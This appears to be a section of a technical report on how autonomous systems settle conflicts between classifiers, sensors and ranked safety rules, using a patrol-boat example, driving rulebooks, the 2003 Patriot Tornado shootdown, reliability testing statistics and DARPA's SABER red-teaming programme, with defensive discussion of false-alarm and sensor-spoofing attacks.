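Suppose the patrol boat detects another contact ahead. Two of its three classifiers output "buoy", the third outputs "boat", and the radar shows the contact moving. The weights are still 0.2 for each classifier and 0.3 for the radar. The patrol boat's priorities are to avoid harming people, then to hold its patrol area, then to keep to its schedule. The patrol boat can stay on course or turn away.

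| Method | How it settles the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the classifiers | The most common label wins | "Buoy" by two to one, so continue |
| Weighted sum | The label with the most weight wins | "Boat" by 0.5 to 0.4, so turn |
| Veto by any rule | One broken rule blocks the answer | The mooring rule rejects "buoy", so turn |
| Least expected cost | Each outcome's cost counts in proportion to its probability | Turn if a crewed boat is likely enough |
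| Strict priority order | The most important priority decides, and lower ones only break ties | Turn, because continuing puts people at risk |
| Abstention and referral | The system leaves the choice to an operator | Slow down and wait for an answer |

The majority vote is wrong partly because it leaves out the radar. The weighted sum includes the radar, but its weights depend only on how much the designer trusts each source. They would be the same if the boat were deciding whether to photograph the contact, where a mistake would hardly matter.

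To find the least expected cost, let a collision cost 1,000 and a turn cost 10, and let p be the chance that the contact is a crewed boat. Assume that continuing would hit a crewed boat and that turning always avoids it. Continuing then has an expected cost of 1,000p, so turning is cheaper whenever

p > 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

If buoys and crewed boats are equally common, and each classifier is right 90% of the time independently of the others, a two-to-one vote for "buoy" leaves a 10% chance of a crewed boat. That is well above 1%, so the boat using the classifiers should turn even without the radar. If the radar shows movement for 80% of crewed boats and 5% of buoys, detecting movement raises the chance of a crewed boat to 64%.

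Without the radar, a unanimous vote for "buoy" would lower the chance to about 0.14%, and the boat should continue. But if the classifiers always make the same mistakes, three votes give no more evidence than one, so the chance is 10% again and the boat should turn. What the boat should do can therefore depend on whether the classifiers are assumed to fail independently.

The cost figures matter just as much. If a collision is given a cost of 10,000, the boat should turn once the chance of a collision reaches 0.1%. Somebody has to choose the cost of a collision, which means putting a value on people's lives.

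### Ranking priorities instead of pricing them

Ranking rules in a strict priority order avoids having to set a numerical weight for breaking each one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook ranks rules by importance, though some rules may share a rank and others may have no agreed order. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. For example, the rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as possible even when it can't avoid a collision.

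One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. The patrol boat might have three plans:

| Plan | Chance of hitting people | Distance outside the patrol area | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 64% | 0 m | 0 minutes |
| Turn inside the area | 0% | 0 m | 6 minutes |
| Turn across the boundary | 0% | 150 m | 2 minutes |

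The rule about people eliminates continuing. Both turns do equally well on that rule, so the patrol-area rule decides between them. The boat turns inside the area, which takes four minutes longer but breaks only the least important rule.

If the boat's owners hadn't agreed on whether the area or the schedule matters more, they could leave those two rules unranked. Both turns would still be better than continuing, but neither would be better than the other, so the developer could choose. Censi and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage, because a regulator can settle the important priorities and leave the details to manufacturers.

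A rulebook also identifies the least bad plan when every plan breaks some rule, whereas a set of vetoes would block them all.

The order of the rules can be hard to justify. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to brake and a slower impact. When avoiding fault ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed.

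Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices alone, and that priorities about safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They considered every priority open to discussion except that human safety comes first. By contrast, *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of test questions about conflicting traffic rules, fixes a single order of nine categories. Pedestrians' lives come first, people directing traffic outrank traffic lights, and defensive driving comes eighth.

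### Small risks at the top of the order

A strict priority order handles uncertainty badly. If any chance of harming people outweighs every lower priority, the patrol boat must change course for a contact with a one-in-a-million chance of being crewed. Taken literally, the top priority would mean the boat could never leave harbour, because every trip carries some risk of harming people.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold. The system then compares plans by their excess risk:

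excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0).

All plans below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so lower priorities can decide between them. With a threshold of 1%, the patrol boat would turn in the same cases as under the earlier cost calculation. But if the cost of a turn rises to 500, the cost calculation favours turning only when the chance of a crewed boat is above 50%, while the rulebook still requires it above 1%.

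The choice of risk measure can reverse the result. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards people on a pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody will step into the road whatever the car does, and a further 0.9% chance that somebody will cross if the car slows, having mistaken this for an invitation. The rule measures harm as the square of the speed at impact:

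| Plan | Chance of a collision | Average harm | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Move one metre sideways | 0% | 0 | 0 |

On average, slowing gently is worse than keeping going, but it is better in the worst case. A rule that tolerates a 0.1% chance of collision lets the car keep going, while a stricter rule makes it brake or move sideways. The example also shows that a cautious-looking action can increase the danger when other people react to it, so designers shouldn't assume that a fallback is safe just because it is slower.

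*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the best plan under such a rulebook. The algorithm applies the rules in order of rank, each time considering only the plans left by the previous rule. If some plans meet a rule's threshold, it keeps them all as equally acceptable. Otherwise, it looks for the plans that exceed the threshold least. The algorithm can stop early and still give a proven limit on how far its plan may fall short of the best. But the proof takes the risk estimates as given, so it offers no protection if an attacker has falsified them.

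### Can large weights imitate a strict order?

If each rule is either broken or not, a weighted sum can exactly reproduce a strict ranking of the rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, gives a broken rule the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 to the sum and breaking all the others adds 7, so no combination of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a violation of the top rule.

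Weighting rules by priority stops working when violations vary in size, because a large enough violation of a minor rule can outweigh a small violation of a major one. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation to save time. Their controller replans ten times a second, and enforcing a strict order of priorities would require several optimisations in each cycle. They run one instead, with penalties that range from 1 for efficiency to 100 million for safety. They describe the result as a bias towards the higher priorities, not a guarantee.

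The test used 150 simulated drives built from recorded traffic. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller's compliance averaged only 0.04 percentage points below that of a replay of the human drivers. It fell further on some rules, by 2.3 points for the speed limit and 2.1 points for staying on drivable surfaces. The simulator gave the controller the true position of everything around it, so the test doesn't show what happens when perception is wrong.

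### Do ranked rules match human judgement?

Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with people's preferences between pairs of driving manoeuvres in 92 scenarios. The ranked rules chose the same manoeuvre as the group of annotators 80.9% of the time. A random forest trained on such preferences reached 82.3%, so the ranking, which people can read and check, was only slightly less accurate. The median annotator agreed with the group only about 84% of the time, so any single ranking has little room to improve.

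Changing the order to suit each scenario raised agreement to 85–86%. This figure may be too high, because Chang and colleagues appear to have tuned the orders on the same preferences they used to score them. Their example is still persuasive. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the standard order favoured swerving to keep a safe distance, but most people preferred that the car hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

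The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues checked whether only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the ranked rules produced a different choice in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the result in 171. An organisation that publishes its priorities but not the exact definitions of its rules therefore leaves much of the system's behaviour unspecified.

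### Turning caution against the system

If an attacker uses easily produced false alarms to make the patrol boat turn away 30 times a day, and each turn costs 10, the daily cost is 300. Every three or four days, that adds up to the cost of a collision, without any real boat having to come near.

False alarms can also make a system ignore real ones. Suppose crewed boats cause one genuine alarm every ten days, and ordinary mistakes cause two false alarms a day. The attacker then adds 30 more:

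| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 2.1 | 32.1 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Daily cost of turning every time | 21 | 321 |
| Expected daily cost of never turning | 100 | 100 |

If the software updates its estimate of p from experience and minimises expected cost, it will stop turning during the attack. It would then hit a crewed boat about every ten days. Software that follows a rulebook with a 1% threshold will also stop turning, because the risk from each alarm has fallen below the threshold. Under a strict order without a threshold, the software keeps turning, so people in crewed boats stay safe, but the attacker can delay the patrol indefinitely.

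Changing the number of sources needed to raise an alarm only moves the weakness. Suppose five sources can each report danger, and the boat turns when at least k of them do:

| Reports needed to turn | Sources to falsify for a false alarm | Sources to silence to hide a real boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a veto by any source) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 (a majority) | 3 | 3 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 5 | 1 |

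If an alarm requires k of n sources to agree, an attacker must corrupt k of them to cause a false alarm and n − k + 1 to hide a real boat. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising both requires more sources. Extra sources help only if one attack can't reach several at once.

Fallbacks can be frequent even without an attack. Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller fell back to gentle braking in 0.58% of its planning cycles because the calculation failed or took too long. At ten cycles a second, that is an average of once every 17 seconds, although the failures probably came in clusters. An attacker could try to create the difficult scenes that cause these failures.

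Censi and colleagues say that ranking safety rules highest lets a car learn its lower-ranked rules from data without compromising safety, even if the data are adversarial. This is plausible for learned preferences about comfort or the usual clearance from a parked car, but the ranking doesn't protect the information that the safety rules rely on. In their collision experiment, the planner swerved in response to detected vehicles, and a convincing false detection could presumably cause the same swerve.

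### Making false alarms less useful

A limit on how often the system can fall back is safer if it changes the response to further alarms instead of switching it off. If the patrol boat ignores alarms after the tenth in a day, an attacker can trigger ten alarms and then send a crewed boat into its path. After several alarms, the patrol boat could, for example, continue at low speed for the rest of the night or ask another vessel to take over part of the area.

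Making each fallback cheaper often helps more. If a slight change of course costs 2 instead of 10, 30 false alarms a day cost 60 instead of 300. Turning the boat also becomes worthwhile at a chance of 0.2%, so even with the many false alarms in the table, ignoring every alarm would no longer be cheaper.

Designers can also give less influence to sources that are easy to forge. The traffic-sign voters weighted each model by how dangerous its mistakes were, but a designer who expects an attack must also consider who can fake a signal and how easily. Suppose an attacker can make a fifth of all buoys appear to move on radar. The radar would then show movement for 24% of buoys instead of 5%. A radar reading of movement would multiply the odds of a crewed boat by about 3 instead of 16, and the chance of a crewed boat in the worked conflict would fall from 64% to 27%. That is still far above 1%,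 so the boat should turn.

A source can be allowed to make the system more cautious but not less. Broadcast position messages are easy to forge, so the boat might slow down when a message reports a vessel, but never cancel a radar warning because a message identifies the contact as a buoy. A high-ranking source can also be easy to fake. *DriveCombo* ranks people directing traffic above traffic lights, which is normally sensible, but an attacker could pose as one of them by wearing a high-visibility jacket.

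The priorities also need protection. Chang and colleagues suggest changing them to suit the situation, such as by letting an ambulance on duty put progress above some road rules. If software infers the situation from its sensors, an attacker may be able to change the priorities by faking the situation. A safer design accepts such changes only in a signed command from someone authorised to give it. An opponent can jam the radio link, so the boat's standard priorities must be acceptable when no command arrives.

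Some changes are safe enough to allow without that authority. Censi and colleagues prove that three operations never reverse a preference already in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no agreed order, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a rule at the bottom. A local operator could be allowed to make these changes, while only a higher command could rank schedule above safety.

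### The Patriot accident of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, lists several factors that contributed to the accident, none of which was deliberate interference with the Patriot system.

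The Patriot system identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The system's classification rules covered the many types of such missile available worldwide, and the Tornado matched them when it began descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The rules also took account of whether a contact replied to an identification signal. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery could send the encrypted form of the signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry found that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But the codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole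 identification system.

The Patriot rules counted a missing reply towards a hostile classification. This was weak evidence, because a hostile missile and a friendly aircraft with a fault both fail to reply. On the patrol boat, the receiver abstains when a contact broadcasts nothing.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

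The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The most important failure for designing conflict rules may be that the crew saw no conflict to settle. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the people meant to check the software had little evidence of their own.

### How well do people settle conflicts in a hurry?

The Patriot case shows that a trained crew with a minute to decide can approve a wrong classification, but a single accident can't show how often this happens. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), a commentary that applies the case to military AI, argues that people naturally defer to automated systems that appear confident. It cites no study for this claim, although the inquiry's account of the crew's training is consistent with it. The commentary recommends exercises where the AI gives plausible but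 wrong advice, which would address the training gap the inquiry found.

People also disagree when they aren't under pressure. In Chang and colleagues' study, annotators judged driving manoeuvres, and the median annotator differed from the group in about one comparison in six. An operator can therefore be wrong too, and their answer is most useful when they have information that the models lack.

A system can rely on that answer only if it arrives in time. At 10 metres per second, the patrol boat covers 600 metres in a minute. By the earlier calculation, it must begin its fallback 180 metres from a stationary contact. If the operator takes a minute to reply, the boat must send its query when the contact is at least 780 metres away. If it slows to 2 metres per second first, it covers only 120 metres while it waits.

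The boat should therefore start its fallback before it asks for help, so that a slow answer delays the boat without endangering it. But if one boat raises 30 false alarms a day and each takes five minutes to resolve, they take up two and a half hours of an operator's time, and ten boats would need 25 hours a day. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

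Acting first and asking later works for the patrol boat because it can reverse a turn. A missile crew can't recall a missile that has hit its target, but if the threat is real, they may die if they wait.

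## How can the reliability of the whole arrangement be tested?

A designer needs random trials to estimate how often the system fails by accident, and deliberate attacks on the complete system to show what an opponent could make it do. Researchers have attacked votes, rule checks and limits on actions, but mostly one or two at a time. An American programme to attack whole military systems in the field is under way but has no public results yet.

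### What a million clean trials prove

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing all n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

A million trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most three in a million. Two hundred such trials, the number in the admission test for the launch-interceptor programs, support a limit of only 1.5%. A single patrol boat would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

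One failure in a million trials raises the limit from three in a million to about 4.7 in a million. If engineers then repair the fault, they change the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces a million frames in a little over nine hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If the boat met 60 vessels in that time, the test is closer to 60 trials than to a million, so the limit is about 5%.

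None of this applies to inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose the system fails on one in a billion possible inputs. A million random trials have a 0.1% chance of including such an input, so the system will almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds one of these inputs by searching can use it repeatedly.

The same arithmetic does work for a fixed attack. If the attack fails in all of 300 randomly chosen scenes, it probably succeeds in fewer than 1% of scenes like them. But that limit depends on the attack as much as on the system, so a better attacker may succeed far more often.

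### A test plan

The first step is to attack the whole system and judge it by its behaviour. For the patrol boat, the attack succeeds if the boat passes too close to a crewed vessel. Changing one classifier's label isn't enough, because the vote or the radar rule may still correct it. Tests on single members also miss attacks on the voter, the radio link and the fallback.

The tester should then tell the attacker how the voter weighs its members, which rules it checks and what triggers the fallback. Several defences that did well in their designers' tests failed completely once attackers tailored their attacks to them. Repeating the test with less informed attackers shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If attacks succeed 5% of the time without inside knowledge and 60% with it, one leaked design document could remove most of the protection.

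A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. The tester can check this by switching the defences off and seeing whether the attack then works. It also helps to report how long the attacker searched, and to freeze the system's settings before the test so that nobody can tune them to the attack.

For every input, the tester should record which members failed and whether they gave the same wrong answer. The tester can then use a metric such as redundancy effectiveness to measure how much shared failures reduce the expected benefit. The tester should report results for ordinary and attacked inputs separately, because members that rarely fail together on ordinary pictures may all fail on a picture designed to fool them.

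Testers can remove each part in turn to see what it contributes, but this understates the contribution of parts that stop the same attacks. Suppose the vote alone stops 60 of 100 attacks, the rule check alone stops 60, and 50 of those are the same attacks. Together they stop 70. Removing either one lowers the total by only ten, so a designer might conclude that neither matters much, yet removing both lowers it to zero. Testers should therefore also remove parts in pairs. They should also let the attacker redesign the attack for each version of the system.

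Finally, the tester has to measure false alarms, delay and the computing power used, because a system that never let the boat leave harbour would pass every collision test. If the patrol boat checks its surroundings ten times a second and one check in 10,000 raises a separate false alarm, it will have about 86 false alarms a day. At 10 metres per second, an extra half-second of processing adds five metres to the boat's stopping distance. The slowest responses matter more than the average, and the tester should measure them in crowded scenes, since an attacker may try to overload the system.

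### Coverage and certainty

Joint failures are harder to count for object detectors than for classifiers, because one image may contain many objects and a detector can be right about some of them. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, published in October 2026, propose two measures that count objects instead of whole images:

coverage = 1 − average of (errors that every detector makes / all objects)

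certainty = 1 − average of (errors that at least one detector makes / all objects)

The averages run over the test images. "All objects" means the real objects in an image plus any false ones a detector reports. Suppose an image shows a boat that two detectors both find, a buoy that only one finds, and a log that neither finds. Coverage is then two-thirds and certainty is one-third. Older versions of the measures, which count an image as wrong if it contains any error, would give zero for both.

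Nagao and Machida argue that the share of objects a voting system gets right must lie between the share that every detector gets right and the share that at least one detector gets right. Any sensible vote keeps an answer that every detector gets right, and no vote can correct a mistake that every detector makes. A tester can therefore calculate the range before choosing a voting rule.

They tested the measures on 2,000 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, with no attacker. One set-up ran the same detection model on pictures from up to five cameras mounted side by side, and another ran up to five different models on one camera's pictures. The table also gives mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors where 1 is perfect, under three voting rules. The first rule keeps a detection if any member reports it, the second if at least half do, and the third only if all do.

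| Members | Coverage | Certainty | Precision, any | Precision, half | Precision, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| One model, three cameras | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| One model, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Three models, one camera | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Four models, one camera | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
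| Five models, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Different models gave more coverage than different cameras, which fits the other evidence that variety among members matters more than their number. Extra cameras raised coverage but made the combined result less accurate under every voting rule. This is partly because Nagao and Machida scored every camera on the objects visible from the central one, and the cameras farther to the side saw those objects less well.

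Voting can therefore perform poorly even when coverage is high. It would reach the upper limit only if the voter selected a correct detector every time. If only one detector in five reports a boat, the votes look the same whether or not the boat is real. Accepting such reports admits false objects, but rejecting them also discards real ones.

Coverage can rise because a detector gets worse. In the example with the boat, the buoy and the log, suppose one detector reports a fourth object that isn't there. The other detector doesn't make this mistake, so coverage rises from 67% to 75%. Certainty falls from 33% to 25%, which is a good reason to report both measures.

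Nagao and Machida also compared all 35 possible groups of three from seven models. The group with the highest coverage, 0.947, had a precision of about 0.56 under both of the more permissive voting rules. That was lower than the 0.570 one of its members scored alone, and lower than the 0.588 scored by RetinaNet, the best single model in their baseline test. No group of three scored higher than 0.593.

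They suggest using the two measures to choose the voting rule, with a unanimous vote for groups with high certainty. Groups with higher certainty tended to do better under a unanimous vote, but that vote still had the lowest precision of the three rules in all 35 groups. It would make sense only where a false detection does much more harm than a missed object, a difference the precision score doesn't account for.

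They advise choosing a third model that has low certainty when paired with each of the existing two. In their main example, this identifies the model that adds the most coverage, but the difference from the next-best choice is only 0.006. Low certainty can also mean that the new model is inaccurate.

The upper limit may be the most useful part for testing against attacks. If coverage falls to 40% on attacked images, no voting rule can get more than 40% of the objects right, so the designer needs different members or another sensor instead of different weights.

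### SABER: attacking military systems in the field

Researchers usually run such tests on recorded or simulated scenes. DARPA wants to run them on working vehicles and drones through its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme. It announced the programme on 29 January 2025, according to *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025). DARPA plans to build a model red team, a group that plays the opponent, and to test ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

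DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), makes the case for field tests. Most earlier attacks took place in laboratories, where the attacker had direct access to the model and complete control of its input. In the field, light, weather, glare and viewing angle change, and the attacker must first gain access. Laboratory results may therefore be misleading. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

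Field conditions could also make attacks more dangerous. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack. SABER's red team can use physical objects, attacks on the models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that testing had focused too much on the model, when an opponent could also attack the surroundings, sensors, data and links between components.

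The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Uncrewed ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Expected sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite positioning, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make missions fail |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

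A government team carries out the attacks with tools that contractors supply. It gets no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance, although it may try to obtain them during the exercise. It may alter the steering by deceiving the AI, but may not tamper with the steering directly.

Under these conditions, SABER should show how hard an attack is for a capable outsider. A test in which the attacker starts with full knowledge of the design shows how badly the system can fail after a leak, and could reveal weaknesses that SABER would miss.

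Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides for prospective contractors, gives the formula for scoring the red team:

effectiveness = 1 / (aP + bT + cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline, and the targets for the other three are 10%, 20% and 40% above it.

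The effectiveness score can rise without any extra damage. With equal weights and P, T and C all at 0.6, it is 1.67. If the red team cuts time (T) and cost (C) to 0.34 each and P doesn't change, the score rises to 2.34, which meets the 40% target. A faster, cheaper attack is a greater threat, so the score is reasonable for a red team, but a designer who wants to know whether a defence works would need P on its own.

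Average speed is also an incomplete measure of the ground vehicle's performance. A vehicle that detects an attack and slows down safely would count as a success for the red team. If an attack hid an obstacle, the vehicle might keep up its speed until it crashed. Reporting collisions and delay separately would distinguish a defence that works but slows the vehicle from one that fails.

DARPA has begun to award contracts. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reports an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives its value as $3.9 million. On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

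If the 24-month schedule began with the BAE award, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second would end in November 2027. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026. DARPA expected some of the work to be secret, so the full results may never be published. Because the programme tests existing systems and aims to improve the red team, even complete results might not show what a vote or a rule check contributed.

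### What official guidance covers

In its call for proposals, DARPA says that the US Defense Department has well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity but no equivalent for AI. The existing procedures begin with the security requirements and possible routes of attack, continue with tests in which testers and developers cooperate, and end with an assessment by a simulated adversary. Bastian's slides propose the same sequence for AI. They also state that, as of March 2025, no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams. The programme had not yet started to produce any.

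The advice on backups and fallbacks from Kunertova and RAND is more general. It can help keep a service running, but it doesn't set a standard for how independent the components that vote should be or how a designer should prove their independence.

### Tests of complete systems

The experiments that come closest to testing a complete system each leave something out:

| Study | Parts tested together | Attack |
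|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Three models and a vote weighted by the danger of mistakes | Probably aimed at single models |
| Gürel and colleagues | A classifier, detectors and weighted rules | Aimed at an imitation of the whole pipeline |
| CARE | Detectors and rules | Certificate covers every sufficiently small change |
| Walter and colleagues | Camera, radar, ship messages and cross-checks | No adaptive attacker |
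| Wen and colleagues | Three modules, a vote and regular restoration | Random damage to modules |
| *Only What You've Signed up For* | One agent and a fixed policy | Adaptive attacker |
| Hajieghrary and colleagues | A driving controller with ranked priorities | None |

None of these studies combines redundancy, voting, rule checks and priorities in one system and tests it against an adaptive attacker. CARE has the strongest guarantee for a combination of models and rules, but it outputs only a label and doesn't cover what a vehicle should do next. The sea trials off Plymouth used real sensors and left the final decision to an operator.

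A designer can't estimate the reliability of the whole arrangement by multiplying the parts' separate failure rates, because the parts may fail on the same attacks. Suppose 20% of a set of attacks get past the vote and 10% get past the rule check. If the two failed independently, 2% would get past both. If every attack that defeats the rule check also defeats the vote, 10% would get past both, and an adaptive attacker will look for those attacks.

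The simulated drives that Wen and colleagues used would be a practical place to start. Another team could add a rule check and ranked priorities to their design, replace the random damage with attacks designed against the whole system, and repeat the drives with each part removed in turn. Simulated collisions harm nobody, so the team could let the attacker keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of time.
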